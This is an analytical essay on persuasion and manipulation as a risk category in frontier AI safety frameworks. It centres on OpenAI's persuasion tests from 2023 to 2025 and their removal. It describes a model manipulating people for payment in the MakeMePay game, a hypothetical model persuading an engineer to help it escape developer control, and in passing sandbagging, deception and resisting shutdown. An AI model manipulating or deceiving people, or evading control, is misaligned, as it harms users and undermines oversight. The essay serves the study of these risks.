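# Persuasion and manipulation as a risk category in frontier AI assessment

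## Persuasion, manipulation and the testing of frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, many developers test it for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers and regulators disagree about whether the ability to change people's minds should be among them. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk from 2023 and dropped the category in April 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind added a category named "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also includes harmful manipulation.

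Some of this disagreement concerns evidence, and some of it concerns what the words cover.

### Kinds of influence

A bank might use a chatbot to advise customers on savings. One customer has £10,000 in an account she can withdraw from at any time. The bank wants her to move the money to an account that pays more interest but charges a penalty for withdrawals in the first five years.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence meant to change what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for rational persuasion, which means giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. For example, a chatbot helping a customer choose between two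 savings accounts sets out both interest rates and the penalty for early withdrawal, asks when she expects to need the money, and leaves the decision to her.

Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Suppose a chatbot is urging a user to lock her savings in a fixed-term account. She has mentioned that she once lost her job, and the chatbot brings this up in message after message until she is anxious enough to want the money out of her own reach. Those messages could all be true. Deception means planting a false belief, for instance that she can withdraw early without a penalty. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. Checking a model's statements for accuracy will therefore catch only some of its manipulation.

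Coercion changes her options but not her view of them, as when the bank threatens to close her current account unless she moves the money. Nudging changes the setting in which she chooses, for example by giving her a form with the box for the five-year account already ticked. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, recommended such defaults to get people to save for retirement. Whether nudges manipulate has long been disputed. Susser and colleagues think some do, depending on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits or corrects a weakness in someone's decision-making. By those criteria, a prominent reminder of the penalty would not be manipulative, but the ticked box probably would be. Even teams that share members classify nudges differently. El-Sayed and colleagues include default options among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, while Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues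 (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish nudging from manipulation.

Real conversations mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Some assessments do not separate the two. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, reports heightened "persuasion and manipulation potential" in recent models as a single finding.

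### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers have tried for decades to find the feature that all manipulation shares. The most familiar proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. Gorin (2014) challenges this proposal in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* He describes a politician who privately doubts that God exists and quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The plan works only if the voters reason, inferring from the quotations that he shares their values and that they should therefore vote for him. Because the politician misleads them, he might still be said to corrupt their reasoning, so Gorin adds a case without any falsehood. A man stands to inherit from a cousin who believes that life without God would not be worth living. He gives the cousin the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, intending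 that the cousin be convinced and take his own life. The cousin reflects on the arguments, accepts them, and does so. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate with nothing but good reasons. One could instead call the act wicked but not manipulative. If Gorin is right, a chatbot that states only true and relevant facts may still be manipulating.

On a second account, the manipulator induces a faulty mental state. Robert Noggle, an early defender, held that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that manipulation is the attempt to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it is out of proportion to the situation. This fits the anxious saver well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that the account has trouble with pressure. A chatbot that raises the five-year account at every login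 until the customer gives in has nagged her. Nagging looks like manipulation, yet she need not believe or feel anything inappropriate. Noggle has more recently answered that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. Perhaps pressure sometimes works this way, but a customer who signs to make the messages stop may have correctly judged that stopping them is worth it.

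Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Secrecy distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion, which are both open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* challenges this definition with a guilt trip described by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is too dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She can see exactly what he is doing, and she cancels the trip anyway. Susser and colleagues regard such cases as failed attempts at concealment, because once someone notices an influence, it becomes one more thing for her to weigh. Klenk replies that manipulation would then vanish whenever the victim spotted it, and that governments would be tempted to train the public to be alert when they ought to restrain the manipulators. If secrecy were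 essential, a notice reading "this chatbot earns commission on the five-year account" would solve much of the problem, but the guilt trip suggests that such a notice might do little.

On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates another person if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons for doing so. Klenk now calls this indifference rather than carelessness, since manipulators can plan very carefully. The account does not require a wish to deceive, so it is easier to apply to software. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of a website owner who lets a program try out page designs and keep whichever sells best. The program may choose a manipulative design that nobody intended. A savings chatbot that its developer has tuned only to increase sign-ups could become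 manipulative in the same way.

Well-meaning parents are the hard case for Klenk's account of manipulation. They count as manipulators because they often choose whatever gets a small child's coat on, without thinking about revealing reasons. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always wrong. The breadth of the category is harder for him to dismiss, and *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) names the risk of classing too many AI systems as manipulative as a key challenge. If most commercial chatbots failed a safety test, it would do little to identify the dangerous ones.

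Some philosophers have stopped looking for a strict definition of manipulation, and Sunstein, who wants a legal right against it, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. AI developers are in a similar position. El-Sayed and colleagues call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Their definition does not require secrecy or intent. Leaving out intent is sensible because nobody can establish whether a model intends anything. The definition is harder to apply to a transcript, because the words alone do not always show whether a statement is manipulative. Klenk observes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint.

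### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Process harm comes from the influence itself, which subverts a person's reasoning regardless of what happens next. Outcome harm results from what the person comes to believe or do.

Outcome harm and process harm can each occur without the other. If the chatbot explains the five-year account honestly, and the customer loses her job a year later and has to pay the penalty, she has suffered an outcome harm from rational persuasion. If it frightens her into the account and the higher interest leaves her better off, she has suffered a process harm but no bad outcome. Some philosophers would question whether the second case involves much harm. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to put each other at ease. The more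 common view is that manipulation counts against an act even when some benefit outweighs it, which explains why a nudge can remain objectionable after its designer has shown that it helps people.

Researchers who test models before release have practical reasons to care about process. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Testers can also inspect a model's messages long before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Two measures therefore recur in this field. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and is a proxy for process harm. Efficacy is how much the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour relative to a comparison group. It is more informative about outcomes, though a changed belief is not in itself a harm.

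### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding when a model crosses a threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the concept in 2023, and lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

The process is easiest to follow for cyberattacks. The developer first names the risk category, then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls this a critical capability level (CCL). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such documents, quotes the company's threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google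 DeepMind measures misuse against a baseline without generative AI, so a model that only repeats what attackers can already do does not reach the threshold. The developer then tests its models, and tries to do so early enough to get a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Finally, it applies safeguards, such as blocking certain requests, restricting who may use the model, or guarding it more closely against theft. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies some of these before a model reaches a threshold.

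A threshold for manipulation can have the same form. Google DeepMind's concerns models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so add to harm at severe scale. Because this threshold is defined by outcomes, a model could manipulate people in small ways every day without coming near it. The wording gives no number for how much change is substantial, and the 2025 review gave Google DeepMind only 10 per cent on its criterion that thresholds be quantitative. The cyber threshold lacks a number too, but a tester can at least observe whether an attack succeeds, whereas testing whether a model changes minds requires human participants.

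If a developer's framework does not include persuasion as a risk category, no test result about persuasion, however alarming, triggers a safeguard under that framework.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 savers to rate, from 0 to 100, how good an idea it is to lock up savings in a five-year account. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the account. The other half, the control group, talk to a chatbot about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the idea again.

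| Average rating | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argues for the account | 40 | 54 | +14 |
| Control group | 40 | 44 | +4 |

The effect is 14 minus 4, or 10 percentage points. The control group's 4 points are unrelated to the chatbot's arguments; people may shift because they have had time to think, or because they guess what the researchers hope to see. Random assignment makes the subtraction fair. If the savers had chosen their own group, those already tempted by the account might have picked the conversation about it.

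An average shift of ten percentage points on such a scale could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Simon compares an average shift of about this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

The choice of control group can change the result substantially. If the control group had read a leaflet in favour of the account and moved by 10 points, the chatbot's measured effect would have been 4 points. Akbulut and colleagues used this stricter kind of comparison. Their control group read information cards that also leaned towards one option, so their figures show what conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading. They report odds ratios rather than percentage points. If 150 of 500 people in the chatbot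 group open the account and 350 do not, the odds are 150 to 350, or about 0.43. If 100 of 500 do so in the control group, the odds are 100 to 400, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, about 1.7, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

These figures don't show how the model persuaded people. An honest chatbot and a manipulative one could both score 10 points, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy. Researchers also cannot ethically cause the severe harm that a safety framework is meant to prevent. In the finance experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the investment funds were fictitious, and participants in Britain could stake an extra bonus of £1. Any conclusion from such a result about someone's life savings, or about an election, rests partly on argument rather than on what the experiment tested.

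## OpenAI's persuasion category, 2023 to 2025

### How persuasion joined the list

In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test their models for nine dangerous capabilities (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). These included cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and "persuasion & manipulation", by which the researchers meant skill at shaping people's beliefs (even towards falsehoods), promoting narratives, and getting people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical acts.

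"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) included persuasion partly because of how it defined an extreme risk. The definition covered harms such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order, including a significant erosion of public discourse. According to the paper, the most dangerous scenarios would probably combine several capabilities. For instance, a model trying to escape its developer's control might need both technical skill and the ability to persuade an engineer to help it.

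In October 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, to assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced the team, listed "individualized persuasion" first among the risks. Madry used the same phrase in a statement to the US Senate. In its update for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI used the broader term "persuasion", which it kept using.

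On 18 December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (Beta). It had four Tracked Categories: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy, which covered abilities such as a model copying itself or doing AI research unaided. Tests for deception and social engineering came under persuasion. Each category had its own risk levels, and a high score in any one category was enough to trigger safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to define the level at which persuasion would be dangerous by itself, which Shevlane and colleagues had not had to do.

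### The four levels

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a campaigner's one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, whereas a model could produce anything up to its level of skill at almost no cost. The company therefore graded models by the quality of human persuasion they could reproduce cheaply. All four definitions begin "Model can create (potentially interactive) content with" and differ in what follows.

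| Level | Wording of the definition | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "comparable persuasive effectiveness to reading a low-quality article" | Such articles are very common and have little impact |
| Medium | "comparable persuasive effectiveness to typical human-written content", for example "an op-ed from a reputable news source" or "1:1 conversation with a typical randomly-assigned individual" | Like hiring a huge, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
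| High | "empirically comparable persuasive effectiveness to a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | "persuasive effectiveness strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action", where the action must rest "on a belief that goes against their natural interest" | A superhuman ability, usable for controlling states or extracting secrets |

The first three levels compare a model's persuasiveness with that of an article, ordinary writing or conversation, and an unusually influential person, respectively. Only the critical level describes a result without comparing it to human persuasion.

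OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. It could keep developing a model that scored high, but it could not continue developing one that scored critical until safeguards had lowered the score. OpenAI called its thresholds in all four categories "speculative" and expected to refine them.

### What a comparison with humans leaves open

Measuring a model against people helps account for the difficulty of the topic, since some opinions are much harder to shift than others and a human persuader faces the same difficulty. The result is also easier to grasp than a shift in percentage points. The comparison relates the model to persuaders society already lives with, such as newspaper columnists and door-to-door canvassers, although a model that only matches them may be less tolerable than it seems because many copies of it could be at work.

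But the human baseline varies between evaluations. For Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, researchers asked study participants to write 250-word arguments and promised a bonus for the most persuasive. OpenAI has used professional articles and internet forum replies at different times. The same model could beat the study participants and lose to the professionals.

The high level is the hardest to define because "country-wide change agent" has no settled meaning. It might be a president, a preacher with a radio programme or the organiser of a mass movement. Such people owe much of their influence to office, fame, organisation and years of repetition, which a model does not acquire by writing better sentences. No test before release could show whether a model matches everything they achieve. The threshold may be far lower than it sounds if the comparison is with a single speech,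 since most speeches by famous people change few minds.

The levels also don't specify the amount of exposure or the audience. The examples for the medium level include both an op-ed, which takes five minutes to read, and a conversation, which might last an hour. A message that works on undecided voters may fail on party members. OpenAI's category covered both beliefs and actions, but only the critical definition explicitly requires anyone to act. Someone might like a candidate more after talking to a chatbot and still not vote.

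More fundamentally, the levels graded the quality of the content, while OpenAI was worried about both quality and quantity. A million mediocre conversations could affect an election more than one brilliant speech. Because the framework had no method for measuring the combined effect of many conversations, a model might stay at medium indefinitely even if people used it widely enough to cause the harm that OpenAI associated with high.

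### The first test: opinions about politics

OpenAI reported its results in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's safety testing. The models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have long since replaced them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reports how much the model changed people's opinions on selected political topics. Participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked to it, and researchers compared the effect with that of professional human-written articles. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Using thresholds fixed in advance, OpenAI judged that the model's text had marginally crossed from low into medium risk.

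OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice separately, on more than 3,800 people in American states without a competitive Senate race, presumably to avoid influencing a close one. Participants either listened to a recording of a person or the model, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI then measured the shift in their hypothetical party preferences. The model's recordings had 78 per cent of the effect of the human ones, and its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the effects of the model's conversations (0.8 per cent) and recordings (−0.72 per cent) were close to zero. OpenAI rated the voice low risk for persuasion.

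This test followed the framework's wording unusually closely, since a conversation with an ordinary person was one of the examples for medium. But the definition does not specify how close to the human effect counts as "comparable", so OpenAI had to choose a margin to decide whether 78 per cent qualified.

GPT-4o scored low in the other three categories. Because a model's overall score was its highest rating in any category, persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

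### Arguments ranked against forum replies

A month later, OpenAI introduced a different test with o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, which was trained to reason at length before answering. The test drew on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members, where users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them.

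OpenAI's *o1 System Card* describes a test that used old posts and persuasive human replies to them. A model wrote its own reply to each post. Human evaluators then read the post with one of the replies and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these grades to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen model reply would be rated above a randomly chosen human one, which it called a percentile. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored 50.2, GPT-4o scored 78.1 and o1-preview scored 81.8. OpenAI rated o1-preview medium risk because it judged the model's arguments to be about as persuasive as human ones but no better than those of "top human writers".

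One of OpenAI's sample posts argues that guests should take their shoes off at the door. Suppose a model writes rebuttals to this and many similar posts, and they beat human replies in 80 of 100 random pairings, for a score of about 80. That is good evidence that the model argues at least as well as the usual contributor to the forum, and it gives some support to a medium rating, but it leaves open whether the model reaches the high level.

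A score of 80 means that the model's reply beats the human reply in 80 per cent of pairings. This doesn't show that the model outperforms 80 per cent of people, although Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* puts it that way. A model would score 80 if each of its replies beat four-fifths of the human ones. It would also score 80 if 60 per cent of its replies beat every human reply and the rest beat half of them (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). The second model would be more worrying, because a propagandist could generate many replies and publish only the best.

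The score also doesn't measure how many people would change their minds. The evaluators read posts written by other people and judged how persuasive each reply was, not whether it had persuaded them. If a typical human reply persuades 5 posters in 100, a reply from a model that scores 80 might persuade 6 or 20. Researchers later tested AI replies on the forum's own users in a field experiment, reported in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

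It is also unclear which human replies the models were compared with. "Persuasive human responses" could mean replies that had earned a delta or any replies that argued against the post. Beating replies that had earned a delta would be a much greater achievement. The scores also changed between reports. The figures that Ars Technica quoted put GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile rather than the 50th, and o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1-preview, at the 77th rather than about the 69th. OpenAI may have changed the evaluators or the sample. Whatever the cause, the shifts were large enough that a difference of a few points between two models meant little.

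The score cannot show whether a model has reached the high level, that of a "country-wide change agent". A prime minister who joined the forum under a pseudonym might well score 60, because the test removes nearly everything that makes a prime minister influential. A model that scored 82 would write better forum replies than the prime minister but still have no national following. A low score would not rule out the high level either, since a model might gain national influence through sheer volume, which the test does not measure.

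In practice OpenAI used other markers, and described anything above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance". But its framework placed superhuman threats at the critical level, where a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. Winning 96 of 100 arguments about a trivial subject would fall far short of that. Top human writers were a more sensible benchmark, but an anonymous forum is an odd place to look for them. In 2026 other researchers compared models with practised persuaders such as debaters and canvassers.

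OpenAI also had people choose the more persuasive of two short political messages, one by the new model and one by GPT-4o. They chose o1-preview's message 54 per cent of the time. This test could show whether models were becoming more persuasive, but it included no human-written messages, so it could not show where any model fell on the framework's scale.

### Two games between models

The remaining tests involved no human participants. In MakeMePay, OpenAI instructed one model to play a successful con artist and manipulate its conversation partner into making a payment. GPT-4o played the partner, which was told it had just received $100 and should be rational about using it. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations and scored the con artist by how often it got paid and what share of the total $100,000 it collected, so no one had to judge how persuasive it was.

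In MakeMeSay, one model receives a secret codeword and must get GPT-4o to say it first without arousing suspicion. If the codeword is "crate", the model might start talking about moving house. Afterwards GPT-4o learns about the game and tries to guess the codeword, and the first model wins only if the guess is wrong. Shevlane and colleagues had described a Google DeepMind version of this game played with an unaware human. OpenAI replaced the human with a model, which made the game easy to repeat but did not test whether a person would be fooled.

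The table lists the main results. OpenAI published GPT-4o's scores on these tests alongside o1-preview's. The figures are for models with safety training unless otherwise noted.

| Model and date of its card | Percentile against forum replies | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment / share of money | MakeMeSay: games won | Persuasion rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 78 | 1% / 0.1% | 26% | Medium (borderline) |
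| o1-preview, September 2024 | 82 | 12% / 3% | 49% | Medium |
| o1, December 2024 | 80–90 | 27% / 4% | about 20% above GPT-4o | Medium |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 80–90 | 79% / 9% (before safety training) | 73% (before safety training) | Medium |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | not reported | 57% / below 21% | 72% | Medium |

The scores in the games rose steeply, but the rating did not change. OpenAI labelled both games "contextual" and based its risk levels on what it called indicators, so the label probably means that the games informed the rating without deciding it. That was reasonable, because the framework's levels up to high were defined relative to human performance and neither game had a human baseline. But it also meant that there was no agreed consequence when a score rose from 1 to 79 per cent.

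A model can score high on one of the two MakeMePay measures and low on the other. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that o3-mini got money in 79 per cent of conversations but collected only 9 per cent of what was available, or about $11 each time it succeeded. GPT-4.5 often asked for only two or three dollars. Deep research, OpenAI's tool for compiling long reports, was paid less often than GPT-4.5 but took a larger share of the money, 21 per cent, when tested without web access. Which of them is the better manipulator depends on whether one worries more about the number of victims or the size of their losses.

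The payment results also mix willingness with skill. Before safety training, o1-preview obtained a payment in 26 per cent of conversations. Afterwards the rate was 12 per cent, mainly because the model refused more often to play the con artist. Training had no such clear effect on o1, whose payment rate rose from 24 to 27 per cent while the amount of money it obtained fell slightly. MakeMeSay avoided this problem because playing a word game breaks no rule. OpenAI observed that success in the game seemed to correlate with a model's intelligence, but deep research later departed from that pattern, winning only 24 per cent of its games, a lower rate than GPT-4o's.

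### Medium, and then a rethink

A medium rating did not delay any release, but it did lead OpenAI to add some safeguards. In the December 2024 system card for the full o1, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had trained the model to refuse more political persuasion tasks. The finished o1 refused to write the messages for the political comparison, so OpenAI could report a result only for the version without safety training. With o3-mini, the company added live monitoring for influence operations and political activity.

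OpenAI also described its evaluations as a lower bound on the risk. Better prompting or further training might bring out more ability, and people who used a model for weeks or months might be affected in ways that a short study would miss. The second limitation is especially relevant to persuasion, because nearly all the evidence came from single replies or conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published in February 2025, dropped the forum test and the political comparison, kept the two games, and again gave a rating of medium. OpenAI wrote that it was "reconsidering" how to assess persuasion in the real world, where much depends on how people personalise content, distribute it at scale and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected on its own platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Personalisation had been in the category's name in October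 2023, and the framework had given cheap mass production as the reason for having the category. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Tracked Categories.

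## OpenAI's removal of persuasion in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, no longer includes persuasion among its Tracked Categories. The three categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means an AI system's ability to speed up AI research. Self-improvement had been part of the old model autonomy category.

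OpenAI also left persuasion out of Research Categories, a lower tier it set up for abilities that do not qualify for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. The tier covers long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), sandbagging (underperforming on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI promised to keep developing tests and threat models (accounts of how an ability could lead to harm) for these categories.

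Some parts of the old category, including social engineering and deception, now appear in other categories. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", and deception falls under undermining safeguards. So OpenAI still meant to study whether a model could trick an employee as a step towards some other harm, but it stopped tracking influence over voters, customers and the public as a danger in its own right.

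The new version also has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped low and medium, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Every persuasion rating it had published was low or medium, so if persuasion had stayed, the new framework would have recorded only that no model had yet reached High. It would not have shown GPT-4o's marginal move from low to medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical 2025 commentary, grants that one could call the lower levels non-functional, but defends them as a scale that helped people think about what different models could do.

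### Five criteria and one sentence of explanation

OpenAI's explanation for the removal is short. It wrote that the framework is for risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms", and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". By severe harm it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

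| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway leads from the capability to a severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in severe harm as defined above |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of 2021 |
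| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it |

OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion fails. Its reference to severe harms suggests the third, but readers have to infer the rest from the definitions.

Under OpenAI's definition, a chatbot campaign that swung a close national election would count as severe only if the new government went on to cause deaths or economic losses on the required scale, because the election result itself involves no deaths and can't be priced. Shevlane and colleagues had counted severe disruption of the political order as an extreme risk in itself, but OpenAI's definition has no such clause. Fraud could in principle reach the economic threshold, but a scheme that took $1,000 from each victim would need 200 million victims to do $200 billion of damage.

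The definition of harm can't be the whole explanation, though, because it changed little. In December 2023 OpenAI had defined catastrophic risk as a risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". That definition didn't mention elections either, yet OpenAI tracked persuasion under it for sixteen months. The older wording was looser, since "many" could be fewer than thousands and severe harm could be something other than grave injury. Even so, OpenAI probably either changed its mind about persuasion or began to apply much the same standard more strictly.

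The plausibility criterion is easier to meet because OpenAI asks only for a causal pathway. It had outlined some in 2023, when it warned that a model at the critical level could help someone control a state or extract secrets. Another would be a model persuading a laboratory worker to hand over a dangerous virus. Each step in such a pathway may be improbable, but the criterion sets no minimum probability.

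Persuasion meets the measurability criterion less well. OpenAI had many test results, but how well a model performs against forum replies or in a con game with another model does not closely reflect its potential to kill thousands of people. Google DeepMind nevertheless judged the measurement problem tractable enough to adopt a manipulation threshold five months after the removal.

Even if persuasion fails this test, that would not explain why OpenAI left it out of the Research Categories. OpenAI created them partly for capabilities that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured", which seems to describe persuasion. It included nuclear and radiological capabilities even though it says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Persuasion is difficult to measure, but researchers can do it with volunteers and a questionnaire.

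Under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, an outcome can count as new if only the cost, the scale or the kind of actor is new, so the long history of propaganda and fraud does not rule persuasion out. In 2021, a small group that wanted to hold a 20-minute private conversation with each of ten million voters would have needed more than 1,600 people working full time for a year. With a capable model, the same task takes some computing time. Cheap mass production was also OpenAI's original reason for tracking persuasion. Persuasion therefore seems to meet the criterion, provided that the conversations change what people do.

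The last criterion is the hardest for persuasion to meet. Opinions usually shift slowly, opponents can respond, and voters can remove a government at the next election. In OpenAI's voice study, the effects had almost vanished after a week. Persuasion can lead to irreversible harm, such as a war that begins on false pretences or a leader who abolishes the next election, but that harm comes some time after the persuasion.

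In the same document, OpenAI promoted AI self-improvement to a Tracked Category, calling it "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable". It warned that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Faster research doesn't injure anyone directly; the severe harm comes later, by routes that OpenAI admits it cannot predict well. If an indirect and uncertain route to harm is enough to justify tracking self-improvement, it is not obvious why a similar route disqualifies persuasion. OpenAI could reasonably reply that losing control of a rapidly improving system would be far worse, and far harder to reverse, than losing an election to a propagandist, but it did not make this argument.

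OpenAI also said that many of the challenges around persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". This concerns who should deal with the risk and has no bearing on any of the five criteria. Pandemics also need a societal response, but OpenAI did not treat that as a reason to stop testing for biological capabilities. If a model reaches the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI plans to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and also to contribute to pandemic preparedness.

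The case for dropping persuasion from the Tracked Categories is fairly good on measurability and the final criterion, but debatable on severity. There is a much weaker case for leaving it out of the framework altogether.

### What OpenAI put in its place

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, listed three ways the company would handle persuasion from then on. According to the announcement, the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse of its products, which includes detecting and disrupting influence operations.

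The table compares these measures with what a Tracked Category would involve.

| Measure | Required test of persuasive ability before release | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked Category | Yes | High and Critical | OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and during development for a Critical one |
| Model Spec | No | None | The model should decline to help manipulate political views |
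| Limits on campaigning and lobbying | No | None | OpenAI can act against customers who break the rules |
| Investigations of misuse | No | None | OpenAI disrupts the operations that it finds |

The Model Spec addresses propensity, or what a model will do, whereas the old category addressed ability. A model that is extremely good at manipulation but reliably refuses to manipulate may be safer than a clumsy one that does whatever a user asks. But refusals can fail, and the harm from a failure depends on the model's ability. For its Tracked Categories, OpenAI therefore tries to test a version of the model that rarely refuses.

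OpenAI's terms of service limit campaigning and lobbying, but the people most likely to run a covert influence operation are the least likely to follow them. OpenAI relies on its investigators to detect these operations. Unlike testers working before release, investigators can see what people do with a model, how often, and with what accounts. This matters because persuasion at scale depends on distribution as much as on the quality of the messages, and researchers cannot observe distribution in a laboratory experiment. However, an investigation begins only after the misuse has started.

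The first two measures, as OpenAI described them in April 2025, are also mainly about politics. A bank that uses a chatbot to frighten customers into opening a five-year savings account isn't campaigning, lobbying or manipulating anyone's political views. Other OpenAI rules may forbid this, but none of these measures would require OpenAI to find out beforehand how well its model could do it.

OpenAI also said it would continue studying the persuasive and relational capabilities of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for recording where images and other media came from, and it has supported bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Such records might help someone who comes across a fabricated video, but they do little for someone who is being persuaded by what she knows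 is a chatbot.

The removal of persuasion may have changed little in practice. As a Tracked Category, persuasion never held up a release, and the refusals and monitoring it prompted closely resemble the measures OpenAI kept. Tracking also does not guarantee precise rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary from 2025, notes that OpenAI gave no details of its capability tests and had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds.

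OpenAI has committed to publishing its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category with each major release, but since April 2025 that commitment has not covered persuasion. If a later model turned out to be far more persuasive than GPT-4.5, the framework would not require OpenAI to discover this before release or to tell anyone.

### Reactions in 2025

The day after the change, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected expert responses for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Experts were split on the framework as a whole, and persuasion was one of several complaints. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Gary Marcus and Max Tegmark, both prominent critics of the industry, attacked a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model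 without comparable ones.

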